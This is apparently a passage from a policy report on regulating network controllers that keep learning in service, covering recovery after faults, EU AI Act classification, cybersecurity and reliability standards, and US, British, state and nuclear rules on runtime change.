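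ETSI lets an authorised user reactivate a model or restart its updates, and lets operators set policies for doing so automatically. A policy based only on network performance could be dangerous. Suppose it deactivates a load-balancing model when dropped calls exceed 1.5 per cent and reactivates it when they fall below 1 per cent. Dropped calls may fall because the faulty model is off, in which case the policy turns the model back on and the problem returns.

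A person should decide when to restart learning. Stewart and colleagues suggest a governance committee that reviews AI results and incidents. If the controller can endanger customers, the engineer who investigated the fault and the manager responsible for the network should both have to approve the restart. The supplier should not be able to restart learning remotely without their approval.

Before they agree, they should have evidence that:

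1. engineers can reproduce the misbehaviour from the records, and the repair prevents it
2. the repaired version passes the usual approval tests and a new one based on the incident
3. nobody has left bad data from the incident in the training set
4. the baseline controller and the handover work on the present network
5. other sites with the same version are safe or have stopped using it

Retraining a degraded model from a similar one may not remove a fault that came from a starting model they share. ETSI describes clusters of models built from the same starting model, and allows an operator to retrain a degraded model from another member of its cluster.

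Operators should return control to the controller in stages and turn learning back on last. Stewart and colleagues recommend that a new AI system first run alongside human decision-makers, then recommend actions for them to approve, and only then act by itself. The same order suits a controller returning to service. As an example of a criterion for moving to the next stage, Stewart and colleagues suggest that 99 per cent of recommendations be correct. As with the filter tests described earlier, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. A controller that makes a recommendation every second could achieve that in five minutes, but it might not meet conditions like those that caused the fault in that time. The criterion should therefore also list the conditions the controller must handle, such as a sunny afternoon, an evening peak and a change in the feeder's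 layout.

If engineers never find the cause, they cannot show that a repair has worked. The operator can still run an earlier version with learning off and narrow limits on its actions, but only if that version has passed its tests on the current network. Otherwise, the operator should keep using the baseline controller.

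## What does European Union law require?

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require some of the safeguards described so far, but only for controllers that it classifies as high-risk. A learning voltage controller may qualify, depending on what else protects the feeder and who operates it, but a radio-network optimiser usually won't.

This section relies on legislation and draft guidance. No authority has yet enforced these duties on a controller in operation, so the classifications below are interpretations of those texts.

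### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) clarified the term "safety component" in July 2026.

A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose. Two new paragraphs in Article 6 deal with optimisers:

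- Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation and convenience.
- Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a household example of this distinction. An AI system that tunes a gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or an explosion, even though it has no safety purpose. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill.

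The draft counts drift as a malfunction, along with wrong outputs and late responses, provided the danger is more than theoretical. Suppliers have to classify a system before they sell it, so for a controller that updates while running, they need to consider the versions it could become as well as the one they are selling.

The wording may leave a gap, because the definition covers risks to people and property but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. If a faulty voltage optimiser could burn out customers' appliances without hurting anyone, its supplier could argue that paragraph 1a excludes it and paragraph 1b does not bring it back in. The gap may not matter much for voltage control, since a voltage high enough to destroy appliances could also start a fire.

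### A voltage controller and a radio optimiser

A learning controller that adjusts inverters to reduce energy losses on a feeder is probably not high-risk if independent relays disconnect the feeder when the voltage gets dangerously high. The European Commission tells suppliers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. If this controller drifts, the relays trip, so customers lose power but no fire starts.

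Without the relays, the learning controller might be the only thing keeping the voltage within safe limits. Its failure could then endanger people, and paragraph 1b would apply even if the supplier sold the controller only to save energy.

A fixed safety filter could have the same legal effect as the relays. The filter would probably not be an AI system, because the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and engineers wrote the filter's rules. The utility could then use the filter and the learner without the high-risk duties. That is reasonable if the filter works, but a filter can fail when the network changes or when it shares a bad sensor with the learner. A supplier who relies on a backup to avoid these duties should have tested it in those conditions. If the filter also learns, it is likely to be high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

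Human approval makes little difference to whether a system is classed as high-risk. The European Commission says a supplier cannot avoid that category just by adding a person to the process. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, but a controller that sends commands to equipment would be unlikely to qualify.

The draft specifically excludes AI that optimises a mobile network or predicts its load. Its one example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure is a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. The best argument for including a radio optimiser is that someone could die if a power-saving controller cut off phones at the edge of a cell and they couldn't call an ambulance. Paragraph 1b might cover that case, but the draft doesn't discuss emergency calls in this context and distinguishes loss of service from physical harm.

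A base station could also come under the Act as a regulated product, because the product laws listed in the Act include EU law on radio equipment. New paragraph 1c mostly prevents this by excluding any outside assessment that a product needs solely because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

| System, used by a designated operator | Likely classification | Main reason |
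|---|---|---|
| Voltage optimiser with independent overvoltage protection | Not high-risk | The backup prevents the harm |
| Voltage controller with no other protection | High-risk | Its failure could endanger people |
| Learned safety filter | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Radio load balancer | Not high-risk, unless emergency calls change the answer | The draft treats it as optimisation |

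### Where the draft guidelines are unclear

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, national authorities are likely to start from the guidelines when applying the Act.

The draft sets a narrower test for infrastructure than for products. For a product such as the gas appliance, the Commission considers the system's purpose and, separately, the danger if it fails. For infrastructure, it mainly considers whether the system directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and it excludes optimisers that don't. But paragraph 1b, which became law two months after the draft was published, applies to the whole Act. An infrastructure optimiser whose failure would endanger people should therefore qualify, even if the draft implies otherwise.

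The Commission also limits the infrastructure category to operators that a national government has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The directive covers organisations whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify them. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same AI system falls outside the category if the company using it has not been identified as critical.

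This reading is open to challenge because the AI Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets and networks necessary for an essential service and does not mention designation. The limit would also miss risks from shared software. If 50 small utilities ran the same controller and none was designated, one faulty update could affect them all, but none would fall under the high-risk rules. A supplier might still build one compliant product so that it could also sell to designated operators, which can require compliance in their contracts without revealing that they are designated.

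The draft's treatment of tools that detect anomalies on the grid is harder to follow.

| Detector in the draft | Classification | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unusual patterns in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk | Listed as an example without further explanation |
| Warns the control centre of likely outages | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several, and a person decides what to do |
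| Finds unusual patterns in grid data for a person to check | Not high-risk | It only adds to the information available |

A drift detector that monitors a voltage controller and alerts the control room would fit all three descriptions, so its supplier could influence the result by how it describes the product.

The Commission also reasons that the outage detector is harmless because a false warning would not cause an outage. This overlooks missed warnings, which the draft's own chapter on products counts as malfunctions. In the 2003 blackout in North America, FirstEnergy's alarm software failed to alert operators. The exclusion is easier to defend if operators have another way to notice the problem.

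The draft is also inconsistent about whether it matters that a network can run without the AI. It excludes a tool that predicts road maintenance partly because the road system can function without it. But it includes a detector of heavy objects on weak bridges, which it calls an additional safety component that isn't needed to manage the bridge. A preamble to the AI Act supports the bridge example, since it describes safety components as parts that infrastructure does not need to function. A strict reading of that preamble would exclude a voltage controller that a feeder can't run without, although mistakes in that kind of controller may be the most dangerous. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law but not to override its articles, and paragraph 1b contains no exception for components that infrastructure needs to function.

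The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. No final version seems to have appeared by 24 November, when Uuk (2026) reviewed the latest developments under the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Is the definition now too narrow?

Lawmakers argued that the old definition was unclear and could classify systems as high-risk without good reason. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union says the high-risk category should include only AI that could harm people or property. It also says late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Avoiding overly broad classification is sensible for power networks. If every learned forecast or controller that reduces power losses needed a full assessment,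 utilities might keep less efficient software with no gain in safety.

The case against the narrower definition is that "optimisation" describes a system's purpose but gives little indication of the harm it can do. Many of the hazardous controllers in earlier sections were optimisers. The supplier also decides what its product is for, subject to checks by national authorities. A supplier that uses the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks must document the decision and register the system in an EU database. A supplier that concludes its optimiser is not a safety component appears to have neither duty, so an authority might first learn of the system after an accident.

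Paragraph 1b largely answers this objection for a single dangerous controller. It works less well for systemic failures, in which each controller may do little harm alone. For example, the draft excludes an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances. The European Commission accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link to harm. The Iberian blackout had no single direct link of that kind either, since it grew as each trip made the next more likely. A test of direct harm suits isolated faults much better than cascades. The Commission could improve the final guidelines by considering what would happen if every copy of a system failed together.

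### When the rules start

The amended Article 113 applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Paragraphs 1a to 1c of Article 6 have no dates of their own, so paragraphs 1a and 1b apply to a grid controller under Annex III from December 2027. One online tracker gives August 2028 for all three paragraphs, which is correct only for regulated products.

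A controller in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If its supplier intended it for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

It is unclear how this exemption applies to a controller that changes itself. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", and whether a modification is substantial depends partly on whether the supplier planned for it in the original assessment. An older controller has no such assessment. A utility that installed one in November 2027 might argue that years of learning never changed the controller's design, even if little of the original model remained.

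### Duties for a controller that keeps learning

The Act does not prohibit high-risk systems from learning in service. It places most duties on the provider, which is usually the supplier, and some on the deployer, which here is the network operator.

**Changes planned in advance.** Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure under Annex III, the provider does this without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

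This resembles the US change control plans for medical devices, except that the FDA reviews those plans before the device goes on sale. An EU provider can approve its own plan, so a weakness in the plan may go unnoticed until an authority asks to see it.

An unplanned change is substantial only if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
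| Weekly updates to 12 parameters within documented ranges | Planned, so no new assessment |
| An update outside those ranges that still meets every requirement | Not substantial, but the provider has to be able to show this |
| A new type of model that makes different errors | Substantial if it affects compliance |
| Using a loss-reducing optimiser as the feeder's overvoltage protection | A new purpose, which can make the system high-risk |

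Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a system, or gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A utility that retrained a supplier's controller beyond the documented plan could therefore become responsible for a model it did not design. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to provide technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

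Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The voltage model described earlier, which learned cause and effect backwards from its own logs, is an example of this risk. The Act does not specify a method or a limit, so providers must choose a remedy, such as adding small test signals or training on independent data.

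Article 15 also requires the system to withstand errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do so. Providers must also address attempts to corrupt the training data.

**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively, recognise unexpected behaviour, override its outputs and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of the tendency to over-trust automation. Nobody can review commands that arrive several times a second, but the Act adjusts oversight to the system's risk and autonomy. For a fast controller, this probably means automatic limits, useful alarms and a well-tested handover. A stop button that pushed the feeder's voltage above its limit, as in the earlier handover example, would not meet the requirement for a safe stop.

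Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in service throughout its life. Where relevant, the data must cover its interactions with other AI systems, which would include other learned regulators on the same feeder. A supplier with customers in several countries may be the only company able to see that the same version is failing at many sites. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

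Providers and deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This is short for a problem that recurs each winter, because a utility that kept logs only for the minimum period would delete the records of one winter's storms before the next winter began.

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority once it finds that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many blackouts. Spain and Portugal had power again within 16 hours of their 2025 blackout, so a similar event might be reportable only because of the injuries or damage it caused.

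Before informing the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A controller that keeps learning could alter itself, so automatically stopping its learning at handover, as recommended earlier, would help the provider meet this duty. The operator must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, so the two should agree in advance who will save the evidence.

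National authorities will enforce these duties for infrastructure. The 2026 amendment gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems built on general-purpose models, but leaves out those in point 2 of Annex III.

### What the cybersecurity laws add

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to many operators that the AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover. It applies to operators of public telecommunications networks of any size and to most medium-sized and large energy companies, whether or not they use AI. These operators must manage risks from suppliers, maintain their systems securely, and prepare backups and crisis plans. These duties would cover an update pipeline for a learning controller.

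NIS2 also requires operators to report incidents that no attacker caused. If a faulty model update cut off a large part of a mobile network, the operator might have to report the outage under NIS2 even if the model was not high-risk under the AI Act.

The electricity cybersecurity code, a 2024 regulation, adds rules for organisations that could disrupt cross-border electricity flows if they were compromised. It requires repeated risk assessments at company, national, regional and EU level, and sets security controls for the most important organisations and their suppliers. Its fastest reporting deadline applies to cyberattacks, so operators may have to decide within hours whether an attack or a learning error is making a controller behave strangely.

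| Law | Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity code | Reportable cyberattack | Designated electricity organisations | 4 hours after recognising that it is reportable |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | Network operator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | 2 days after becoming aware |
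| AI Act | Death | Provider | 10 days after becoming aware |
| AI Act | Other serious incident | Provider | 15 days after becoming aware |

Article 73 of the AI Act reduces duplicate reporting by requiring providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This may apply to a utility that builds its own controller and already reports under NIS2. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Neither NIS2 nor the electricity code requires anyone to test whether a learned policy is safe when nobody is attacking it.

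### Harmonised standards

Providers would normally use harmonised standards to turn phrases such as "as far as possible" into tests. If a system follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these documents in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

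A quality management standard can help a supplier organise its update process, but it doesn't specify how much a voltage controller may safely change between assessments. Until the technical standards are available, providers have to justify those limits themselves, and a utility buying a controller should ask for the reasoning and test results behind them.

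## How do regulators elsewhere approach it?

Outside the EU, few rules mention controllers that learn in service. Some regulators require certain results whatever the technology, and others publish advice about AI. A few make operators disclose the AI they use, and nuclear regulators require their approval before important changes are made. None of the rules, official guidance and press reports below describes a regulator investigating a learning controller that failed in a live network, so how these rules would apply to one is a matter of interpretation.

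### Reliability standards for the North American grid

In April 2024, NERC told the US Department of Energy in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* that more than 1,800 companies must show they comply with over 100 mandatory reliability standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover transmission and the generation that keeps it reliable, but the law excludes local distribution, so state regulators are responsible for a voltage controller on a feeder, the main example so far.

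Transmission grid standards apply to a learning controller much as they do to any other equipment. One of them, EOP-004, requires companies to report certain events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day. These include a voltage at least 10 per cent from nominal for 15 minutes or more. EOP-004 would not require a report if a controller held the voltage 8 per cent too high all afternoon, or made it swing by 12 per cent for ten minutes, though either might break other standards on operating limits. It also doesn't require companies to keep the version of the model that was in control.

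PRC-004, the standard on relay errors, gives the owner of a relay 120 days to establish whether it operated wrongly, and 60 days after finding the cause to plan a correction. That is reasonable for a relay with fixed settings. If the relay updated itself every night, the version under investigation could be up to 120 updates old by the first deadline.

Such a relay is plausible, because NERC suggested that AI could make protection settings adaptive so people would no longer have to change them. NERC also listed voltage and frequency control as possible uses. It called the list preliminary and compiled it partly from a 2016 slide presentation and AI-generated information, so the list is weak evidence that these uses are safe.

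Adaptive relays would also clash with another NERC standard, PRC-027, which requires owners to have a process for reviewing new relay settings. Where a line connects two owners' equipment, each must normally send proposed settings to the other and resolve any conflict before using them. A relay that chose its own settings would skip this step. The owners could perhaps agree on a range of settings instead, but they would have to show that the right breaker still trips first under every combination within the range.

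The cybersecurity standard on configuration changes, CIP-010, is harder to apply because its list of what companies must record does not mention learned parameters. Version 4 requires a baseline record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches on important control computers. Companies must authorise any change from that baseline and, on the most critical systems, check for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

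CIP-010 gives no sensible result for a controller that updates every minute, whether its weights count as software or as data. If each new set of weights counts as new custom software, the operator would need 1,440 authorisations a day. If the weights count as data, the controller could go through 50,400 versions between two checks without any appearing in the record. The tests that CIP-010 requires before some changes concern security controls, so they would not show whether a new version regulates voltage well.

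Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the body that enforces NERC standards in Texas, recommends fitting AI into these existing frameworks. That works for the advisory model Dziho assumes, where an operator reviews each prediction before anyone acts. In Dziho's demonstration, a model for detecting points on a grid with abnormal voltage missed 5 of 21. An operator who also had conventional voltage readings could tolerate that, but a controller that acted on the model's output alone would leave those five uncorrected.

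### Outage reporting in telecoms

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also regulates by results. Under its long-standing thresholds, a mobile operator must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes of outage). The operator has two hours from discovering the outage to notify the FCC, three days to send an initial report and 30 days to send a final one. In 2025, the FCC proposed simplifying the system.

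This measure can miss harm done by learning controllers. The power-saving controller described earlier cut off five phones at the edge of a cell. If it did so in 1,000 cells, 5,000 people would lose service, and the outage would pass 900,000 user-minutes after three hours. But the FCC decided in 2016 that mobile operators should estimate how many users are affected from the number of disabled cell sites. A site that still serves 95 of its 100 phones might not count as disabled, so the outage could continue for weeks without a report.

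Because the threshold applies to each company separately, a fault shared by several companies can also go unreported. Suppose 20 small operators install the same faulty update, and each has 20,000 users who lose service for 40 minutes. Each outage comes to 800,000 user-minutes, so no operator has to report it, although the total is 16 million.

British law uses a broader test. A telecoms company must tell the regulator, Ofcom, about any "security compromise" that significantly affects its network or service. The Communications Act defines this to include anything that compromises availability, performance or functionality, whether or not an attacker was involved. A company could therefore have to report that a controller badly slowed its network, even if no one was disconnected. Companies must also identify and reduce the risks of such compromises in advance. This duty could require them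 to consider runtime updates, but they decide what precautions are enough.

### Advice from security agencies and standards bodies

The most specific advice on runtime change is in the December 2025 principles from CISA and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Besides the limits on active control and the points for human intervention described earlier, the agencies tell operators to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs.

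The agencies let the operator set the numbers. A utility using the voltage controller with a safety filter could adopt the warning level described earlier, three filter interventions in a day.

Much of the rest could go straight into a purchase contract. CISA advises operators to make suppliers:

- disclose the AI features in a product and where its models are hosted
- warn customers if they find signs that the AI can act inappropriately
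- let the operator decide when to disable AI features
- say whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier

The second item would help most with a shared fault, because a supplier may hear of the same problem from several utilities before any of them realises that others have it too.

The principles are less clear on updates. They recommend continuously refining models with new operational data and validating them in simulation before deployment. An operator can do both by retraining offline and testing each version. A controller that learns directly from live data can't follow that sequence, and the principles set no limits on how far or how often it may change. They are also voluntary, and the document states that it overrides no existing legal duty. A utility would break no rule by ignoring every recommendation, although a court or regulator might later ask why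 it did.

In 2023, the US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It applies to every industry and contains no limits for voltage or radio control. NIST has since begun work on a version for critical infrastructure, which could fill part of this gap if it covers models that change after deployment.

In May 2025, Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It sets out good practice on governance, risk and staff skills, and relies on existing licences and laws for enforcement. A British network company therefore has to meet the same duties on safety and continuity of supply whether or not its controller learns, which is close to regulating by outcome.

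### New York's inventory of utility AI

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered its gas, water and electric utilities to report how much AI they were using, after finding that it did not know (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

Utility Dive (2026) reports that each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies and procedures. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must say whether a model uses classical machine learning or generative AI. It also says that reports are due twice a year, starting within 60 days. That puts the first deadline in mid-November. This newspaper is the only source for the twice-yearly schedule.

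The commission uses the same broad definition of AI that CISA takes from federal law. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A switching tool like TenneT's, which searches for good schedules but doesn't learn, would probably have to be listed, and conventional software that regulates feeder voltage might have to be as well. An inventory that includes too much is safer than one that suppliers can avoid by relabelling their systems, but the commission's staff will have to find the few learning controllers among many chatbots, forecasts and inspection drones.

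The reported questions will not help them much. A frozen neural network and one that retrains every night are both classical machine learning. A system that updates daily would also go through about 180 versions between one report and the next. Four more questions would make the inventory far more useful:

1. Can the system's response change without a person approving the change?
2. What limits that change?
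3. What takes over if the system is switched off, and when did staff last test it?
4. Which supplier and version does each site use?

The fourth would let the commission see whether several utilities depend on the same product, which no utility can tell from its own records. The answers would also be useful to attackers, so the commission would have to keep them confidential.

The order is a sensible first step, because a regulator can't write good limits for systems it doesn't know about. But disclosure alone doesn't make a controller safer, and the press reports don't mention any limit on what utilities may use or any duty to report an AI failure.

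### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

Montana has a law on AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it requires much less than its sponsor first proposed. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows the original duties alongside the amendment that replaced them. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) is the current text in the state's code.

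| Duty | Original bill | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | Yes | No |
| Consider the disruption that a shutdown could cause | Yes | No |
| Have a fallback mechanism and a plan for running without the AI | Yes | No |
| Review and test the risk policy every year | Yes | No |
| Have a risk management policy | Yes | Yes, but only after deployment |

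MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening. For a learning controller, that understates the change, because the original bill would have required what an operator needs most when one goes wrong. It also addressed the harm that switching off a controller can cause. Under the current text, a utility can put a learning controller in charge before writing its policy. The section specifies neither a deadline for the policy nor an authority to receive it.

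The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. The law also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply, and the law does not explicitly require that plan to mention AI, so a transmission company might point to an emergency plan it already keeps for NERC.

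Even this duty may not apply to many controllers. It covers only "critical" AI, which *Definitions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) describes as AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The definitions don't explain that phrase. Other states' AI laws use it for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so a supplier could argue that moving a transformer tap is not one. The definitions also exclude narrow procedural tasks and "networking" technologies, which could exempt most radio optimisers.

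The duty is part of a Montana act whose main purpose is to restrict government. The bill allowed the state to limit private use of computing only where the limit was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The enacted definitions list a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, where the original bill listed the ability to shut the AI down and return the facility to human control. The list is not exhaustive, so a regulator could still try to require an off-switch, but it would have to defend the requirement even though legislators had removed shutdown from the list.

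### Prior approval in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators control changes most tightly. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on plant changes (10 CFR 50.59) lets the owner make a change without permission only if it passes eight tests. The owner needs approval if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, or could make important equipment malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed. The commission has been rewriting its rules since a presidential order in May 2025, so the details may change.

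A fixed controller can pass these tests because engineers can compare the old design with the new one. For a neural network that keeps training, the owner would have to show that no future version could fail in an unanalysed way. The failure analysis would probably have to rely on whatever limits the network's output, such as a verified filter, and assume the network could take any action. In practice, the owner would find it much easier to freeze the model.

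In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on principles for AI. It builds on established safety engineering and considers the severity of a potential failure together with the AI's degree of autonomy. It does not create a new licence for AI or relax the existing approval rules. A tool that schedules inspections can therefore face light scrutiny, while a learned controller of a safety function would face the full approval process.

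Operators of power and telecoms networks could not use this process for every update. The United States has fewer than 100 operating power reactors, whereas a single utility might have 1,000 feeders. If each feeder had its own controller, updated weekly, the utility would need 52,000 approvals a year. The useful part is the screening, in which the owner checks each change against published tests, records the result and asks for permission only when a change fails one. The comparison starts from a safety analysis that the regulator has already seen, whereas a supplier's own change plan under the EU's AI Act does not.

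### Should rules single out runtime change?

| Approach | Before a runtime update | After a failure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rules | Usually nothing specific | Report large events and correct the cause | Small or brief failures, and the version responsible |
| Guidance | Advice on tests, limits and fallback | Advice on response plans | Operators who ignore it |
| Disclosure | List the system and the policies for it | No duty reported so far | Changes between reports |
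| Prior approval | Pass the screening tests or ask permission | Show that the repaired system still fits the approved analysis | Little, but it is too slow for frequent updates |

The case for technology-neutral rules is strong. A loose wire can cut off customers' power just as a learned policy can, and a law written only for AI would not have prevented the Florida oscillation or the Iberian blackout. Any definition of AI also gives suppliers a reason to describe their products as something else, and the definitions differ. New York's would cover a tool that only searches, while Montana's covers only systems that use machine learning.

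Most outcome-based rules assume that equipment stays the same between inspections and that investigators can examine the equipment that failed. A relay that updates itself every night changes between inspections, and it can change again after a failure before investigators examine it. A faulty update that does a little harm at many companies can also stay below the reporting threshold at each one.

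A rule could deal with this without mentioning AI by applying to any control equipment whose response to the same inputs can change without a person approving the change. It would cover a neural network that trains in service, a classical adaptive controller and a data file that rebuilds itself every five minutes, as at Cloudflare. It would not cover a frozen model, which existing rules handle fairly well. Operators would register the update rule, its limits and the baseline controller once, keep every version long enough for an investigation, and tell the regulator when the equipment went outside its limits. If they had to file a notice for each update instead, 1,000 controllers that update daily would generate 365,000 notices a year.

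The cost would burden small utilities most, and they often can't examine the inner workings of the products they buy. Regulators could reduce it by letting suppliers register a product once for all their customers, which would also show where the same version was running. A greater worry is that operators would avoid the rule by freezing their models and then neglecting them, which would make drift the main hazard instead of learning. Regulators would need to ask for evidence that a frozen model still suits the network, perhaps once a year and after any major change.

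Operators could also evade the rule by having someone click "approve" on every update. A regulator could discourage this by asking what the person examined and how many updates they have rejected.
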